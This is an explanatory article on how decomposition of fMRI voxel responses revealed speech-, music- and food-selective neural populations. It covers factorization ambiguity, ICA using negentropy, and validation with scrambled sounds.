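# Finding category-selective responses in human cortex by decomposing fMRI voxels

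## Why voxels mix neural populations and how a factorization can separate them

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. It measures this activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue whose signals each combine the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Voxel decomposition approximates the responses of many voxels as weighted sums of a few shared response profiles, in the hope that each profile belongs to a distinct population of neurons. Researchers use it to look for populations that respond to one kind of thing, such as music or faces, and that may overlap too much with neighbouring populations to stand out in any single voxel.

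Two studies are central to this subject. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, measured responses to 165 everyday sounds and found six components, one selective for speech and another for music. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, applied a related method to responses to thousands of photographs. They recovered components for faces, places, bodies and words, which earlier work had established, and, unexpectedly, one for food. Neither algorithm used any description of the sounds or photographs. How much these results show about the brain depends on what a voxel measures and on the assumptions that let an algorithm separate mixed responses.

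### What a voxel measures

Active neurons change the blood flow and oxygen around them, and the scanner detects the change in oxygen, called the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. This signal is an indirect measure of the combined activity of many neurons. Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, considers this the technique's main limit and thinks better scanners are unlikely to remove it. He puts the density of cortex at 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a cube 2.5 mm on a side would hold roughly 310,000 to 470,000. His total for the larger voxels common at the time, 5.5 million neurons in 55 cubic millimetres, is more than three times what his density implies, so such counts are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

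The signal is also a poor measure of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. Logothetis describes recordings in monkeys where the blood response stayed at full strength while spiking was absent, and he concludes that the signal follows a region's input and local processing more closely than its output. A voxel's signal also includes some activity from just outside the voxel, and *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* accounts for this by modeling each voxel as a local average that extends slightly past its edge. The signal's link to metabolism is disputed too. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) reported in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* that the signal and the tissue's oxygen use can move in opposite directions, though noise in the oxygen estimates may account for much of the disagreement.

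For the purposes of decomposition, researchers simplify all this to a weighted sum. *Understanding multivariate brain activity* gives the formula for a simulation with 180 neurons:

hᵢ(s) = Σₖ wₖᵢ gₖ(s)

Here gₖ(s) is the response of neuron k to stimulus s, wₖᵢ is how much that neuron contributes to voxel i, and hᵢ(s) is the voxel's response. According to *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, the weights should not be negative because more neural activity generally goes with more signal. Norman-Haignere and colleagues argue that the weighted responses can simply be added because the blood response is roughly linear in the neural response.

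Pooling can hide a property of the neurons. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at one particular angle, and neurons with the same preferred angle sit together in columns. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* points out that a voxel 2.5 mm on a side samples around 25 such columns with a range of preferred angles. These preferences largely cancel when the responses are added together, so the voxel can respond about equally to every angle even when its neurons are sharply tuned.

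### Category selectivity and the localizer contrast

A region of cortex is category-selective if it responds much more strongly to one kind of stimulus than to all others tested. More than 20 years ago, Kanwisher found cortical regions selective for faces, and she and other researchers later found regions selective for places, bodies and words. All of these regions lie in the ventral visual pathway, the part of visual cortex that recognises objects.

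The usual way to find such a region is a localizer contrast. Researchers show a person faces and a range of other things, and estimate each voxel's response to each condition with a linear model of its time course. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes this voxel-by-voxel analysis as the gold standard of the field. For each voxel, researchers then subtract the mean response to the other things from the mean response to faces, and divide by the uncertainty of that difference to get a t statistic. The voxels above some threshold make up the face region. Khosla and colleagues compared their components with localizer regions defined in this way, using contrasts of the preferred category against all other stimuli and a threshold of 2.5.

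A contrast can only test a category that someone thought of. "There could be other things that we might not think to look for," Kanwisher said in a 2022 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. She also worried that looking for a face region and finding one doesn't show whether faces are a major or minor feature of the pathway.

Even a good guess can fail, because the contrast compares pooled responses. Logothetis warns that subtracting one condition from another separates two functions only if they occupy separate tissue, and that overlapping networks are likely to go unnoticed. This may have happened with food in 1999, when Downing and Kanwisher found no stronger response to food textures than to similar-looking nonfood textures and rejected the idea of food selectivity. Khosla and colleagues think that the food-selective neurons were there, mixed in with others.

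Other methods can also probe overlapping populations. In an adaptation experiment, researchers repeat a stimulus until the response drops, then change one property and see whether the response rebounds. A rebound suggests that the region contains neurons sensitive to that property, though Logothetis objects that the region can inherit the effect from another region that feeds it. Pattern classifiers combine faint differences across many voxels and can often distinguish two conditions when single voxels cannot. An encoding model predicts each voxel's response from a list of stimulus features. All of these methods require the researcher to choose the properties, conditions or features in advance, so they don't solve the problem of finding a category no one thought to test.

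### Responses as a product of two matrices

Decomposition starts from a large table of responses. Call it D, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each voxel, so that each entry is how strongly one voxel responded to one stimulus. In the sound study D had 165 rows and 11,065 columns, the columns coming from ten people. The aim is to find two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

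D ≈ RW

R is a 165 × N matrix with a row for each stimulus and a column for each of the N components. Each column is that component's response profile. W is an N × 11,065 matrix with a row for each component and a column for each voxel. Each row contains that component's voxel weights, which are how much the component contributes to each voxel.

This form follows from the weighted sum over neurons. Suppose that the neurons fall into N populations and that all neurons in population p share one profile, rₚ(s). The terms of the sum then collect into groups:

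hᵢ(s) = Σₚ rₚ(s) Wₚᵢ

where Wₚᵢ is the total weight in voxel i of all the neurons in population p. Written out for every stimulus and every voxel, that is the matrix product. The approximation sign covers the noise of the scanner and the fact that no two neurons in a population are quite alike.

In the sound study, R and W with six components hold 67,380 numbers in total, compared with about 1.8 million in D. Norman-Haignere and colleagues note that so few profiles are not guaranteed to fit the data well or to be interpretable, so it is informative when both happen.

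A factorization can separate neural populations only because their proportions differ across voxels. *Vascular contributions to pattern analysis* describes the common view that each voxel holds the same kinds of cells in slightly different proportions. If the proportions were identical everywhere, the columns of D would all be the same up to scale, and no algorithm could find more than one profile.

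### A worked example

Suppose a patch of auditory cortex contains two populations of neurons, and we measure responses to music, speech and noise. Music neurons respond only to music, so their profile is (1, 0, 0). Pitch neurons respond to any sound with a pitch, including speech, so their profile is (1, 1, 0). Three voxels contain the two populations in different proportions.

| Voxel | Share of music neurons | Share of pitch neurons | Response to music | Response to speech | Response to noise |
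|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The most music-selective of these voxels responds only twice as strongly to music as to speech, although the music neurons do not respond to speech at all. A population's selectivity looks weaker in the raw voxel because other populations share that voxel, an effect called dilution.

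Subtracting the average response to speech and noise from the response to music gives 0.75 in voxel 1, 0.6 in voxel 2 and 0.5 in voxel 3. With enough data, all three would pass a threshold, even though voxel 3 contains no music neurons. Contrasting music with speech alone would correctly exclude voxel 3, but it still wouldn't show that some neurons in voxels 1 and 2 respond only to music.

With the true profiles as the columns of R and the shares as W, the product RW reproduces all three voxels exactly, but so do other pairs of profiles. One such pair is (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Voxel 1 is the first profile alone, and voxel 3 is the second alone. Voxel 2 is 0.4 of the first plus 0.6 of the second, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. The fit is perfect and every weight is non-negative, but anyone who took these profiles to be the true ones would wrongly conclude that the patch has no music-selective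 neurons, only some with a mild bias towards music.

The opposite error is also possible. The profiles (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) fit the data too, with weights of 1 and 0.5 for voxel 1, 1 and 0.8 for voxel 2, and 1 and 1 for voxel 3. This solution leaves out the pitch neurons and instead includes a pure speech population that does not exist.

The general form of the problem is short. For any N × N matrix T that has an inverse,

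RW = (RT)(T⁻¹W)

because T and T⁻¹ cancel in the middle. The new profiles RT and new weights T⁻¹W fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. In the example, the T with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) turns the true profiles into the diluted pair. Some choices of T are harmless, since they only reorder the components or rescale them, which is one reason why component responses come in arbitrary units. Others change the scientific claim. A ban on negative numbers excludes many choices of T, but in this example it still leaves infinitely many. Norman-Haignere and colleagues say as much about their own case: the factorization "is not unique and must be constrained by additional criteria".

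A nearly pure voxel would help. If a fourth voxel held only music neurons and responded (1, 0, 0), one of the two non-negative profiles would have to be (1, 0, 0), up to scale, because any response to speech or noise in a profile that contributes to the voxel would show up in its total. This would determine the music profile but not the pitch profile, which could still be (0, 1, 0).

Otherwise one has to make an assumption, such as that every population has some voxel to itself, which would let one read the profiles off the most extreme voxels. That assumption is false for the music neurons in the original three voxels, and using it would give (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the diluted pair again. The assumption therefore determines which populations are found, and a wrong one gives a wrong answer that still fits the data perfectly. Norman-Haignere and colleagues assumed that each component's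 weights across voxels depart from the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, and they searched for such weights with a variant of independent component analysis. Khosla and colleagues used a Bayesian form of non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative values in the profiles or weights.

Selectivity does look diluted in real voxels. In the 10% of voxels with the most significant weight on the music component, that component made up 49% of the total weight, and a component that responds to sounds with pitch made up another 20%. The speech component made up 70% of the weight in its corresponding voxels, which fits the fact that speech selectivity, unlike music selectivity, is easy to see in raw voxels. For food, Khosla and colleagues correlated responses with people's ratings of how salient food was in each picture. The correlation averaged 0.53 for the food component and 0.41 for the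 1% of voxels with the highest weights on it.

A factorization can create selectivity as well as uncover it, as the imaginary speech population shows. When a component is more selective than its voxels, it may have recovered a population that the voxels mix with others, or it may exaggerate that population's selectivity. Khosla and colleagues found that the face component and the top face voxels were equally selective. This counts against the idea that the algorithm sharpens every profile, but less strongly than it seems to. If some voxels contain almost only face-selective neurons, they would fix the face profile, as the fourth voxel fixed the music profile, but the food profile could still drift.

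### Pooling, mixed neurons and superposition

In the example, the scanner mixes the responses of music neurons and pitch neurons. These are different cells, and an electrode beside one of them would record its response unmixed. So there is a correct way to separate the responses, even if the voxels do not contain enough information to find it.

Single neurons can also respond to several variables at once, such as the pitch and loudness of a sound, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Higher scanner resolution can't separate these responses, because they come from the same cell. A factorization might return one profile for pitch alone and one for loudness alone that together describe the region well, even if no single neuron matches either profile.

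We cannot tell from voxel data alone which of these situations holds. Voxel 1 could contain two populations in equal parts, or one population of identical neurons that each respond (1, 0.5, 0). The diluted pair of profiles describes the second possibility. In discussing pattern classifiers, Logothetis likewise points out that two patterns of activity do not imply two types of neural population.

Artificial neural networks also mix features within single units. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. Researchers can read every unit exactly, so the measurement loses nothing, but the features are too numerous for the same kind of factorization. Voxel decomposition looks for six components among 11,065 voxels, whereas in superposition the features outnumber the units, and a factorization with only a few components cannot recover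 them all. Finding them takes the extra assumption that only a few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on the activity of larger ones, rely on this assumption.

The three look much alike mathematically. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* treats a voxel as a weighted combination of the units of a deep network, and notes that researchers usually model single neurons the same way. A good fit from a weighted sum therefore doesn't show where the mixing happens.

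### What "hypothesis-free" means

Both studies have the phrase "hypothesis-free voxel decomposition" in their titles. The phrase is accurate in the narrow sense that the algorithm receives only the matrix D, without stimulus labels or voxel positions. If a component responds to music and its weights cluster in one part of the cortex, neither result was specified in advance. The McDermott Lab says more exactly that the method works "without needing to explicitly enumerate a set of specific hypotheses".

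The researchers still make many choices, beginning with the stimuli. Norman-Haignere and colleagues started with 280 everyday sounds, dropped those that online listeners had trouble recognising, and kept the 160 that people rated as most frequently heard. They then added five clips of foreign speech because they had a hypothesis to test, that responses to the sound of speech might differ from responses to its meaning.

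The choice of stimuli limits what an algorithm can find. Without speech in the worked example, the music neurons and the pitch neurons would have the same profile over music and noise, (1, 0), so no algorithm could separate them. Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment cannot reveal selectivity for things missing from the stimulus set, and that the proportions of different kinds of stimulus probably also have some effect on the results.

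Researchers also choose which voxels to analyze. The sound study drew on a broad region of the temporal and parietal lobes and kept the 64% of sound-responsive voxels that responded consistently from one scan to the next. Researchers must also choose the number of components and an algorithm, which makes an assumption about either the weights or the profiles.

Researchers name the components after the factorization. Khosla and colleagues ranked the pictures by how strongly each component responded to them and looked at the top 25 for each participant. The top pictures for one component showed food, but they also tended to have warm, saturated colours and curved shapes, so "food" was at that point one of several hypotheses about what the component responds to.

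## Speech and music components from responses to 165 sounds

Before 2015, researchers had repeatedly found cortex that responds to speech, but they had little evidence of cortex that responds to music. The McDermott Lab notes that its own unpublished work had also failed to show clear music selectivity. Norman-Haignere and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Most experiments compared only a few kinds of sound, which made it hard to distinguish a response to music from a response to pitch or another property of music. Testing many varied sounds would help with this. Music selectivity might also be diluted by other responses in every voxel, in which case factorizing the voxel responses could reveal it.

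### The listeners, the sounds and the scans

Ten native English speakers aged 19 to 27 took part. None had taken formal music lessons in the previous five years, though some may have had lessons as children. Such lessons probably matter little, because Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2021), in *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*, found a very similar music component in ten people with almost no training.

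The sounds were two-second recordings of, for example, a man speaking, a toilet flushing, typing, a dog barking and a guitar. A sound counted as recognizable if online listeners picked its name from ten options at least 80% of the time, and 238 of the 280 candidates passed.

Each sound played in a block of five repetitions, in the 2.4-second gaps between one-second scans, so that the scanner noise did not cover it. One repetition was slightly quieter than the others, and listeners pressed a button when they heard it. This task gave them a reason to attend equally to sounds as different as a pop song and a vacuum cleaner. The researchers chose to test many sounds rather than repeat a few, so a session of about an hour and a half had room for only one block per sound. Everyone did two sessions and eight people did a third, so a voxel's response to any one sound comes from two or three blocks.

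For each voxel and sound, they averaged the second to fifth scans of the block, skipping the first because the blood response lags behind the sound. They then expressed this average as a percentage change from the voxel's response to silence.

### Choosing reliable voxels

With so little data per sound, many voxels contain mostly noise. Norman-Haignere and colleagues kept a voxel only if it responded more to sound than to silence (p < 0.001) and its responses to the 165 sounds were similar in the first two sessions.

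The obvious way to measure similarity is a correlation, but that would have removed much of primary auditory cortex, the first cortical stage of hearing. Many voxels there respond strongly to almost every sound. What little variation they show between sounds is largely noise, so the correlation between sessions is low even though the voxels respond consistently. The researchers used this measure instead:

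r = 1 − ‖v₁ − proj(v₁)‖ / ‖v₁‖

Here v₁ and v₂ are the voxel's responses in the two sessions, proj(v₁) is the part of v₁ that a rescaled copy of v₂ explains, and the double bars mean length. The fraction is therefore the length of the unexplained part of v₁ divided by the length of v₁.

If a voxel responds (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) to three sounds in one session and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) in the next, the correlation between the sessions is −1, but r is 0.84. The researchers set the cutoff for r at 0.3 and report that the exact cutoff made little difference.

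The matrix D holds the 11,065 surviving voxels from all ten people side by side. By construction, everyone shares the same response profiles and only the voxel weights can differ between people, so the analysis cannot show that each person's data would have produced the same profiles alone.

### Reduction and whitening

For six components, the matrix T that turns one solution into another equally good one has 36 free numbers. The main algorithm, a variant of independent component analysis (ICA), determines them in two steps.

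It begins with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few patterns that capture the most variance in a matrix:

D ≈ USV

With six components, U is a 165 × 6 matrix of response profiles, S is a diagonal matrix of six scale factors, and V is a 6 × 11,065 matrix of voxel weights. This reduces the data from 165 dimensions to six and whitens them, meaning that the six rows of V are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

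These first profiles are poor candidates for neural populations, because the first one captures as much variance as a single profile can, even if that means blending several populations. But they narrow the choice. If the true weights are also uncorrelated, and we scale them to equal variance, they must be a rotation of the rows of V (ignoring the sign of each component). A rotation in six dimensions has 15 free angles, one for each pair of components, so whitening determines 21 of the 36 numbers. This relies on the weights being uncorrelated, which the second algorithm does not assume.

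### Why the right weights should look least Gaussian

The second step chooses the 15 angles, using the fact that the sum of independent quantities tends to have a more Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than the quantities themselves. For example, one die is equally likely to land on any number from one to six, but the total of two dice is most likely to be seven, and the total of ten dice roughly follows a Gaussian curve.

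Suppose that music neurons and pitch neurons each have a non-Gaussian pattern of weights across voxels, and that the two patterns are independent. A wrong rotation mixes them, so that each row of weights is, for example, half music and half pitch, and looks more Gaussian than either original. We can therefore search for the populations by rotating the weights until they are as non-Gaussian as possible.

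The algorithm measures the departure from a Gaussian by negentropy:

J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y)

H is entropy, which is larger when values are more spread out and harder to predict, and y_gauss is a Gaussian variable with the same variance as y. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so J is zero for a Gaussian and positive for anything else. The algorithm searches for the rotation that maximizes the total J over all components.

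Suppose two populations both have exponentially distributed weights, with many voxels near zero and a few far above it. Each has a negentropy of about 0.42 (using natural logarithms), for a total of 0.84. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces new weights that are a sum and a difference of the old ones, with negentropies of about 0.19 and 0.07. The total drops to 0.26, so the search would reject this rotation. If both populations had Gaussian weights, the total would be zero at every angle, and the data could not show which angle is right. ICA can therefore handle at most one Gaussian component.

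Most ICA programs estimate negentropy with a shortcut formula. Some use kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and can miss a distribution that differs from a Gaussian mainly by being lopsided. Norman-Haignere and colleagues instead sorted the weights into a histogram and computed the entropy directly, which detects any kind of departure from a Gaussian. This method needs a lot of data. According to the documentation for *npica*, a Python version of the algorithm on PyPI, it tends to work well with around 10,000 data points, and the study had slightly more than that.

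The search itself is brute force. The program takes two components, a and b, and tries a grid of angles θ:

w′ₐ = cos θ · wₐ + sin θ · w_b

w′_b = −sin θ · wₐ + cos θ · w_b

It keeps the angle with the highest negentropy, moves on to another pair, and continues until no rotation of any pair helps. It then multiplies all these small rotations together into one matrix T̂ and computes the final profiles and weights:

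R = UST̂⁻¹ and W = T̂V

The rotation, like any such T, does not change the fit to the data, so only the shape of the weight distributions determines whether the analysis yields a music component or a blend of music and pitch.

### A second algorithm with a Gamma prior

The weights of different neural populations may well be correlated. If music neurons and pitch neurons tend to occupy the same part of cortex, a voxel with many of one will often have many of the other. An algorithm that requires uncorrelated weights would then have to distort at least one of the response profiles.

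Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore repeated all their analyses with a model that doesn't have this requirement. It treats each voxel weight as a random draw from a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. Depending on its shape parameter, the distribution can pile up near zero with a long tail or look almost like a bell. They estimated this parameter separately for each component, so one population can be tightly clustered and another widespread. After adding Gaussian noise to the model to account for the scanner, they found the response profiles that make the measured data most probable, averaging over all possible voxel weights.

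Under the Gamma prior, the weights of different components are independent, but the weights inferred from the data can still be correlated. The inferred weights cannot be negative, whereas the rotation algorithm allows negative weights.

The two algorithms produced very similar profiles and weights, so the music component is not an artifact of forcing the weights to be uncorrelated or of using negentropy as the criterion, the two most arbitrary parts of the first method. The agreement is a weaker test of the assumptions the algorithms share. Both treat a voxel as a weighted sum of a few shared profiles, and both assume that the weights are independent and non-Gaussian. If the assumption about the weights were wrong, both algorithms could be wrong and still agree.

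### Skewed and sparse weights

The researchers could check one part of the shared assumption, that the weights are non-Gaussian. A linear mixture of Gaussian variables is still Gaussian, so if the underlying weights had been Gaussian, no rotation would have produced weights that still looked non-Gaussian in independent data. In such data, the weights of all six components were skewed, with a long tail on one side, and sparser than a Gaussian, with more values near zero and more extreme values. For every component, a curve with adjustable skew and sparsity predicted left-out weights better than a Gaussian did. The rotation algorithm was not biased toward sparsity, since it could equally have found weights less sparse than a Gaussian.

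This shows that the data have the skew that the method relies on. It doesn't quite show that the method separated the underlying patterns correctly, because a mixture of two strongly skewed patterns is still somewhat skewed.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues think the skew and sparsity come from anatomy. Neurons with similar preferences tend to cluster, so a population contributes a lot to a few voxels and almost nothing to the rest. If a population filled a tenth of the voxels evenly and was absent elsewhere, its weights would have a skewness of about 2.7, compared with zero for a Gaussian. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding a population scattered thinly across the whole region with only slight variation in density. The weights of such a population could be close to Gaussian, leaving little skew or sparsity for the algorithm to use.

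### Why six components

The number of components is the only free parameter in the main algorithm. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used two methods to choose it. In one, they measured how much of the explainable variance different numbers of components captured. Explainable variance is the variation in responses between sounds that remains after correcting for scanner noise. Six components captured more than 80% of it.

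Adding components never worsens the fit to the same data, so this figure is not enough to choose how many to use. The researchers therefore tested how well each number of components predicted responses in data left out of the fit. Predictions were best with six components, and any beyond those mostly described noise that did not recur across scans.

The researchers warn against concluding that auditory cortex has only six kinds of response. The number of components they could detect depends on the scanner's resolution, the noise, and how much the sounds differ along each dimension that neurons respond to. They did not vary where sounds came from, for instance, so they could not have detected a population tuned to location. *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues, 2022) reports finer measurements, made with electrodes inside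 the skull, that revealed a response not among the six components. Singing produced this response, but neither speech nor instrumental music did.

The components were stable when the researchers reran the analysis on random subsets of 100 sounds, with a median correlation above 0.95 between the new profiles and the originals. The subsets all came from the same 165 sounds, so this is only weak evidence of what a very different collection would give.

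### What each component responds to

Norman-Haignere and colleagues numbered the components in order of how well simple acoustic measures explain them, starting with the best explained. The reliability column in the table gives the correlation between a component's profiles in independent scans. The last column gives the component's average share of the total weight in the 10% of voxels where its weight was most significant.

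| Component | Strongest responses | Where the weights concentrate | Reliability | Share of weight in top voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sounds with low-frequency energy | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 2 | Sounds with high-frequency energy | High-frequency parts of primary auditory cortex | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Broadband sounds that change rapidly | Behind primary auditory cortex | 0.70 | 0.30 |
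| 4 | Sounds with pitch | In front of primary auditory cortex | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 5 | Speech | Superior temporal gyrus, to the side of primary auditory cortex | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 6 | Music | In front of primary auditory cortex, and behind it on the left | 0.92 | 0.49 |

(One sentence in the paper puts component 3 in front and component 4 behind, but its discussion section has them the other way round, as does its account of the overlap between pitch and music.)

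Components 1 and 2 are a useful check on the method because primary auditory cortex was already known to contain a map of sound frequency. Researchers usually measure this map by playing pure tones. Norman-Haignere and colleagues did this with their own listeners, and the weights of the two components lined up with the map's low- and high-frequency areas.

Component 3 looks the least secure of the six. Its profile is the least reliable, and even in its best voxels the other five components make up 70% of the weight. The researchers raise the possibility that it belongs to a third pathway, one for environmental sounds.

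For component 5, every sound that produced a high response was speech, and songs with lyrics produced the next-highest responses. Laughter, crying and animal calls produced a larger response than sounds without a voice but a far smaller one than speech, so the component is unlikely to simply detect voices. The five foreign-language clips produced at least as strong a response as English, even after the researchers excluded languages that a listener had studied for a year or more. The component's response to speech therefore doesn't depend on meaning. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that it reflects an intermediate stage of processing that deals with units such as phonemes and syllables.

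Component 6 responded mainly to music. Of the 30 sounds that drove it most, listeners had classed 28 as music. The other two, wind chimes and a ringtone, both have a melody, so they also support this interpretation. Speech has pitch too, but it produced only a low response.

For all six components, the maps of voxel weights were more similar across people than expected by chance (p < 0.001). Since the algorithm did not use voxel locations, this is strong evidence that the components reflect anatomical organization rather than noise. The maps were broadly similar in the two hemispheres. Component 6 had higher weights in the left hemisphere, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.055).

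### Acoustic features or categories

Music differs acoustically from other sounds, so component 6 might respond to some simple acoustic property that most music has. The researchers tested this by measuring how much of each profile they could predict from acoustic measurements and how much from category labels.

To measure acoustic features, the researchers passed each sound through a simulation of the cochlea, the inner-ear organ that splits sound into frequencies. They measured the energy in six frequency bands and the strength of temporal and spectral modulation at many rates and scales. Temporal modulation is fluctuation over time, such as the rapid clicking of a keyboard. Spectral modulation is fluctuation across frequency, such as the evenly spaced harmonics of a note with a clear pitch. Between 30 and 33 online listeners also sorted each sound into one of 11 categories, including instrumental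 music, vocal music, English speech, foreign speech, animal vocalizations and mechanical sounds. The listeners agreed closely with one another.

The acoustic measures explained 86%, 76%, 68% and 67% of the explainable variance in components 1 to 4. Adding the category labels improved these figures little or not at all. In components 5 and 6, the labels alone explained more than 80% of the variance in each, significantly more than the acoustic measures did, and adding the acoustic measures brought little improvement. The labels did better in these two components even though a list of 11 categories describes a sound much more crudely than a table of its frequencies and modulations.

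This rules out only the acoustic properties that the researchers measured. They averaged each measurement over the full two seconds, which discards the order of events, a large part of what makes a melody or a sentence. Component 6 could therefore still respond to a more complicated acoustic pattern in music that the averages don't capture. Their second experiment, which scrambled speech and music in time, tests this possibility more directly.

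### Music selectivity in raw voxels

Norman-Haignere and colleagues also ran a conventional search on the same data, which should have found less selectivity for music if the decomposition was necessary. Using only the first session, they compared each voxel's response to music with its response to all other sounds, controlling for the acoustic measures. They selected the 10% of each person's voxels with the most significant preference for music, then measured those voxels' responses in the other sessions so that chance noise in the first session could not inflate the result.

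The voxels preferred music, but their responses declined gradually from the most effective sound to the least, whereas the response of component 6 was close to all-or-nothing, high for music and low for other sounds. Acoustic measures and category labels explained about equal amounts of the voxels' responses. From these voxels alone, one could reasonably have concluded that the region responds to acoustic features that happen to be common in music. The same search for speech found voxels that were clearly selective, and acoustics could not account for their selectivity.

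To see how much the components overlap, the researchers calculated what share of a voxel's total weight belongs to each one:

share of component i = uᵢ / Σⱼ |uⱼ|

Here uᵢ is the voxel's weight on component i, after rescaling all the profiles to the same variance, and the sum runs over all six components. They picked the best voxels for each component from two sessions and measured the shares in a third. The last column of the table gives the results. In the best music voxels, much of the remaining weight belongs to the pitch component, as expected from the anatomy, since both components have large weights in front of primary auditory cortex. This overlap is a particular problem for a conventional analysis, because most music has pitch, so the pitch neurons in these voxels also respond to it.

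Components 2 and 3 have even lower shares in their best voxels than music does. Speech is the exception. Its neurons seem to occupy a stretch of cortex with few neurons from other components mixed in, which may be why researchers found speech selectivity so much earlier.

Using these shares to explain why earlier studies missed music is somewhat circular, because the shares come from the same factorization that produced the music component and are correct only if the component is. For speech, some voxels come fairly close to the pure fourth voxel that fixed a profile in the worked example. The researchers found no voxels with comparably high shares for music, so the sharpness of the music profile depends more on the assumption that the weights are independent and non-Gaussian. The music component therefore needs evidence from outside the factorization more than the speech component does.

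## How the speech and music components were tested

Norman-Haignere and colleagues named components 5 and 6 after looking at their responses to the 165 sounds, so the names might fit those sounds but not others. A better test is to predict how each component should respond to sounds that weren't used in the factorization, and then scan people while they listen to those sounds.

### Computing a component's response to new sounds

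The weights make such a test possible, because they should not change when the same person returns to the scanner and hears something else. Let W be the weights from the first experiment and D_new the same voxels' responses to the new sounds. Then D_new ≈ R_new W, and only R_new, the components' responses to the new sounds, is unknown. Norman-Haignere and colleagues solved for it by least squares:

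R_new = D_new Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

There are far more voxels than components, so much of the noise in individual voxels averages out. The algorithm does not run again, so the new data cannot influence which components it finds.

In the earlier example of music neurons and pitch neurons, suppose we scramble a piece of music so that it keeps its pitch but no longer drives the music neurons. The three voxels, which all responded 1 to the intact music, now respond 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With the true weights, the formula gives a response of 0 for the music neurons and 1 for the pitch neurons. The music component loses its whole response, even though the most music-selective voxel loses only half of its response.

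Any mistake in the weights also distorts the estimated responses to new sounds. If researchers use T⁻¹W instead of W, the formula returns R_new T, which mixes the populations just as the original wrong answer did. The diluted component, with its profile of (1, 0.5, 0), would fall from 1 to 0.5 and appear to confirm a mild preference for music. The imaginary speech component would be easier to detect because it does not respond to intact music, yet the formula would give it a full response to scrambled music, which makes no sense for speech neurons. New sounds can therefore expose some wrong factorizations, but they may not expose a component that is only somewhat blurred.

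### Scrambled speech and music

Eight of the ten original listeners heard intact and scrambled excerpts of speech and music, each two seconds long. The speech came from eight German speakers and the music from eight big-band recordings. The researchers scrambled the excerpts with a method called quilting. A program cuts a recording into 30-millisecond segments and reorders them so that the changes between neighboring segments resemble those in the original. It then joins the segments to avoid audible seams. Quilting preserves the brief sounds within the segments but removes the syllables, melodies and rhythms.

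The experiment used German speech to separate the sound of speech from its meaning. Two listeners had studied German at school. One heard Russian instead, and the other heard German because the Russian recordings were not yet available. Leaving both out made no difference to the results. Listeners pressed a button whenever an excerpt repeated, to keep their attention on the sounds.

Component 5 responded more to intact speech than to scrambled speech (t(7) = 7.24, p < 0.001), and component 6 responded more to intact music than to scrambled music (t(7) = 6.05, p < 0.001). Components 1 to 4 responded about equally to the intact and scrambled versions. The effect of scrambling therefore depended on both the component and the kind of sound, an interaction that the researchers report as F(1,5) = 7.37, p < 0.001. (Those degrees of freedom would give a p value of about 0.04. The design implies 5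 and 35, which fit the reported value.)

They repeated the comparison in the raw voxels most selective for music. These voxels also responded less to scrambled music (t(7) = 4.82, p < 0.01), but the drop was much smaller than in component 6, as one would expect if those voxels also contain other neural populations.

The experiment rules out frequency content as an explanation, along with any other feature that fits into 30 milliseconds. It also counts against pitch, because component 4, which responds to pitch, hardly changed. The scrambled music must therefore still have had plenty of pitch, and something else must have caused the drop in component 6. This is also some evidence that the factorization separated the two populations properly, since a pitch component with music neurons mixed into it should have changed when the music was scrambled.

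Slow modulation remains a possible explanation. Speech rises and falls in loudness at roughly the rate of its syllables, and music does so with its beat. Quilting disrupts these fluctuations as well as melodies and words, so neurons tuned only to slow fluctuations could also respond less to quilted sounds. The experiment also does not identify which features of speech component 5 responds to. The component might, for instance, also carry information about who is speaking.

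### Synthetic sounds with matched acoustics

Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, directly tested whether modulation explains the responses. In everyday sounds, modulation is correlated with other properties. Speech has a typical pattern of modulation, so a modulation model can predict the responses of speech neurons even if they respond to something else in speech. To separate modulation from these other properties, the researchers synthesized sounds that match natural ones in modulation but are otherwise as unstructured as possible.

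They started from a standard model of hearing. Its first stage imitates the cochlea, and its second stage applies more than 100 filters, each tuned to one rate of temporal modulation, between 0.5 and 128 cycles per second, and one scale of spectral modulation. Each feature k of the model has an output mₖ(t) that varies over time. The blood response is too slow to follow this variation, so the researchers treated a voxel's response vᵢ as a weighted sum of time averages:

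aₖ = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ g(mₖ(t)) dt

vᵢ = Σₖ zₖᵢ aₖ

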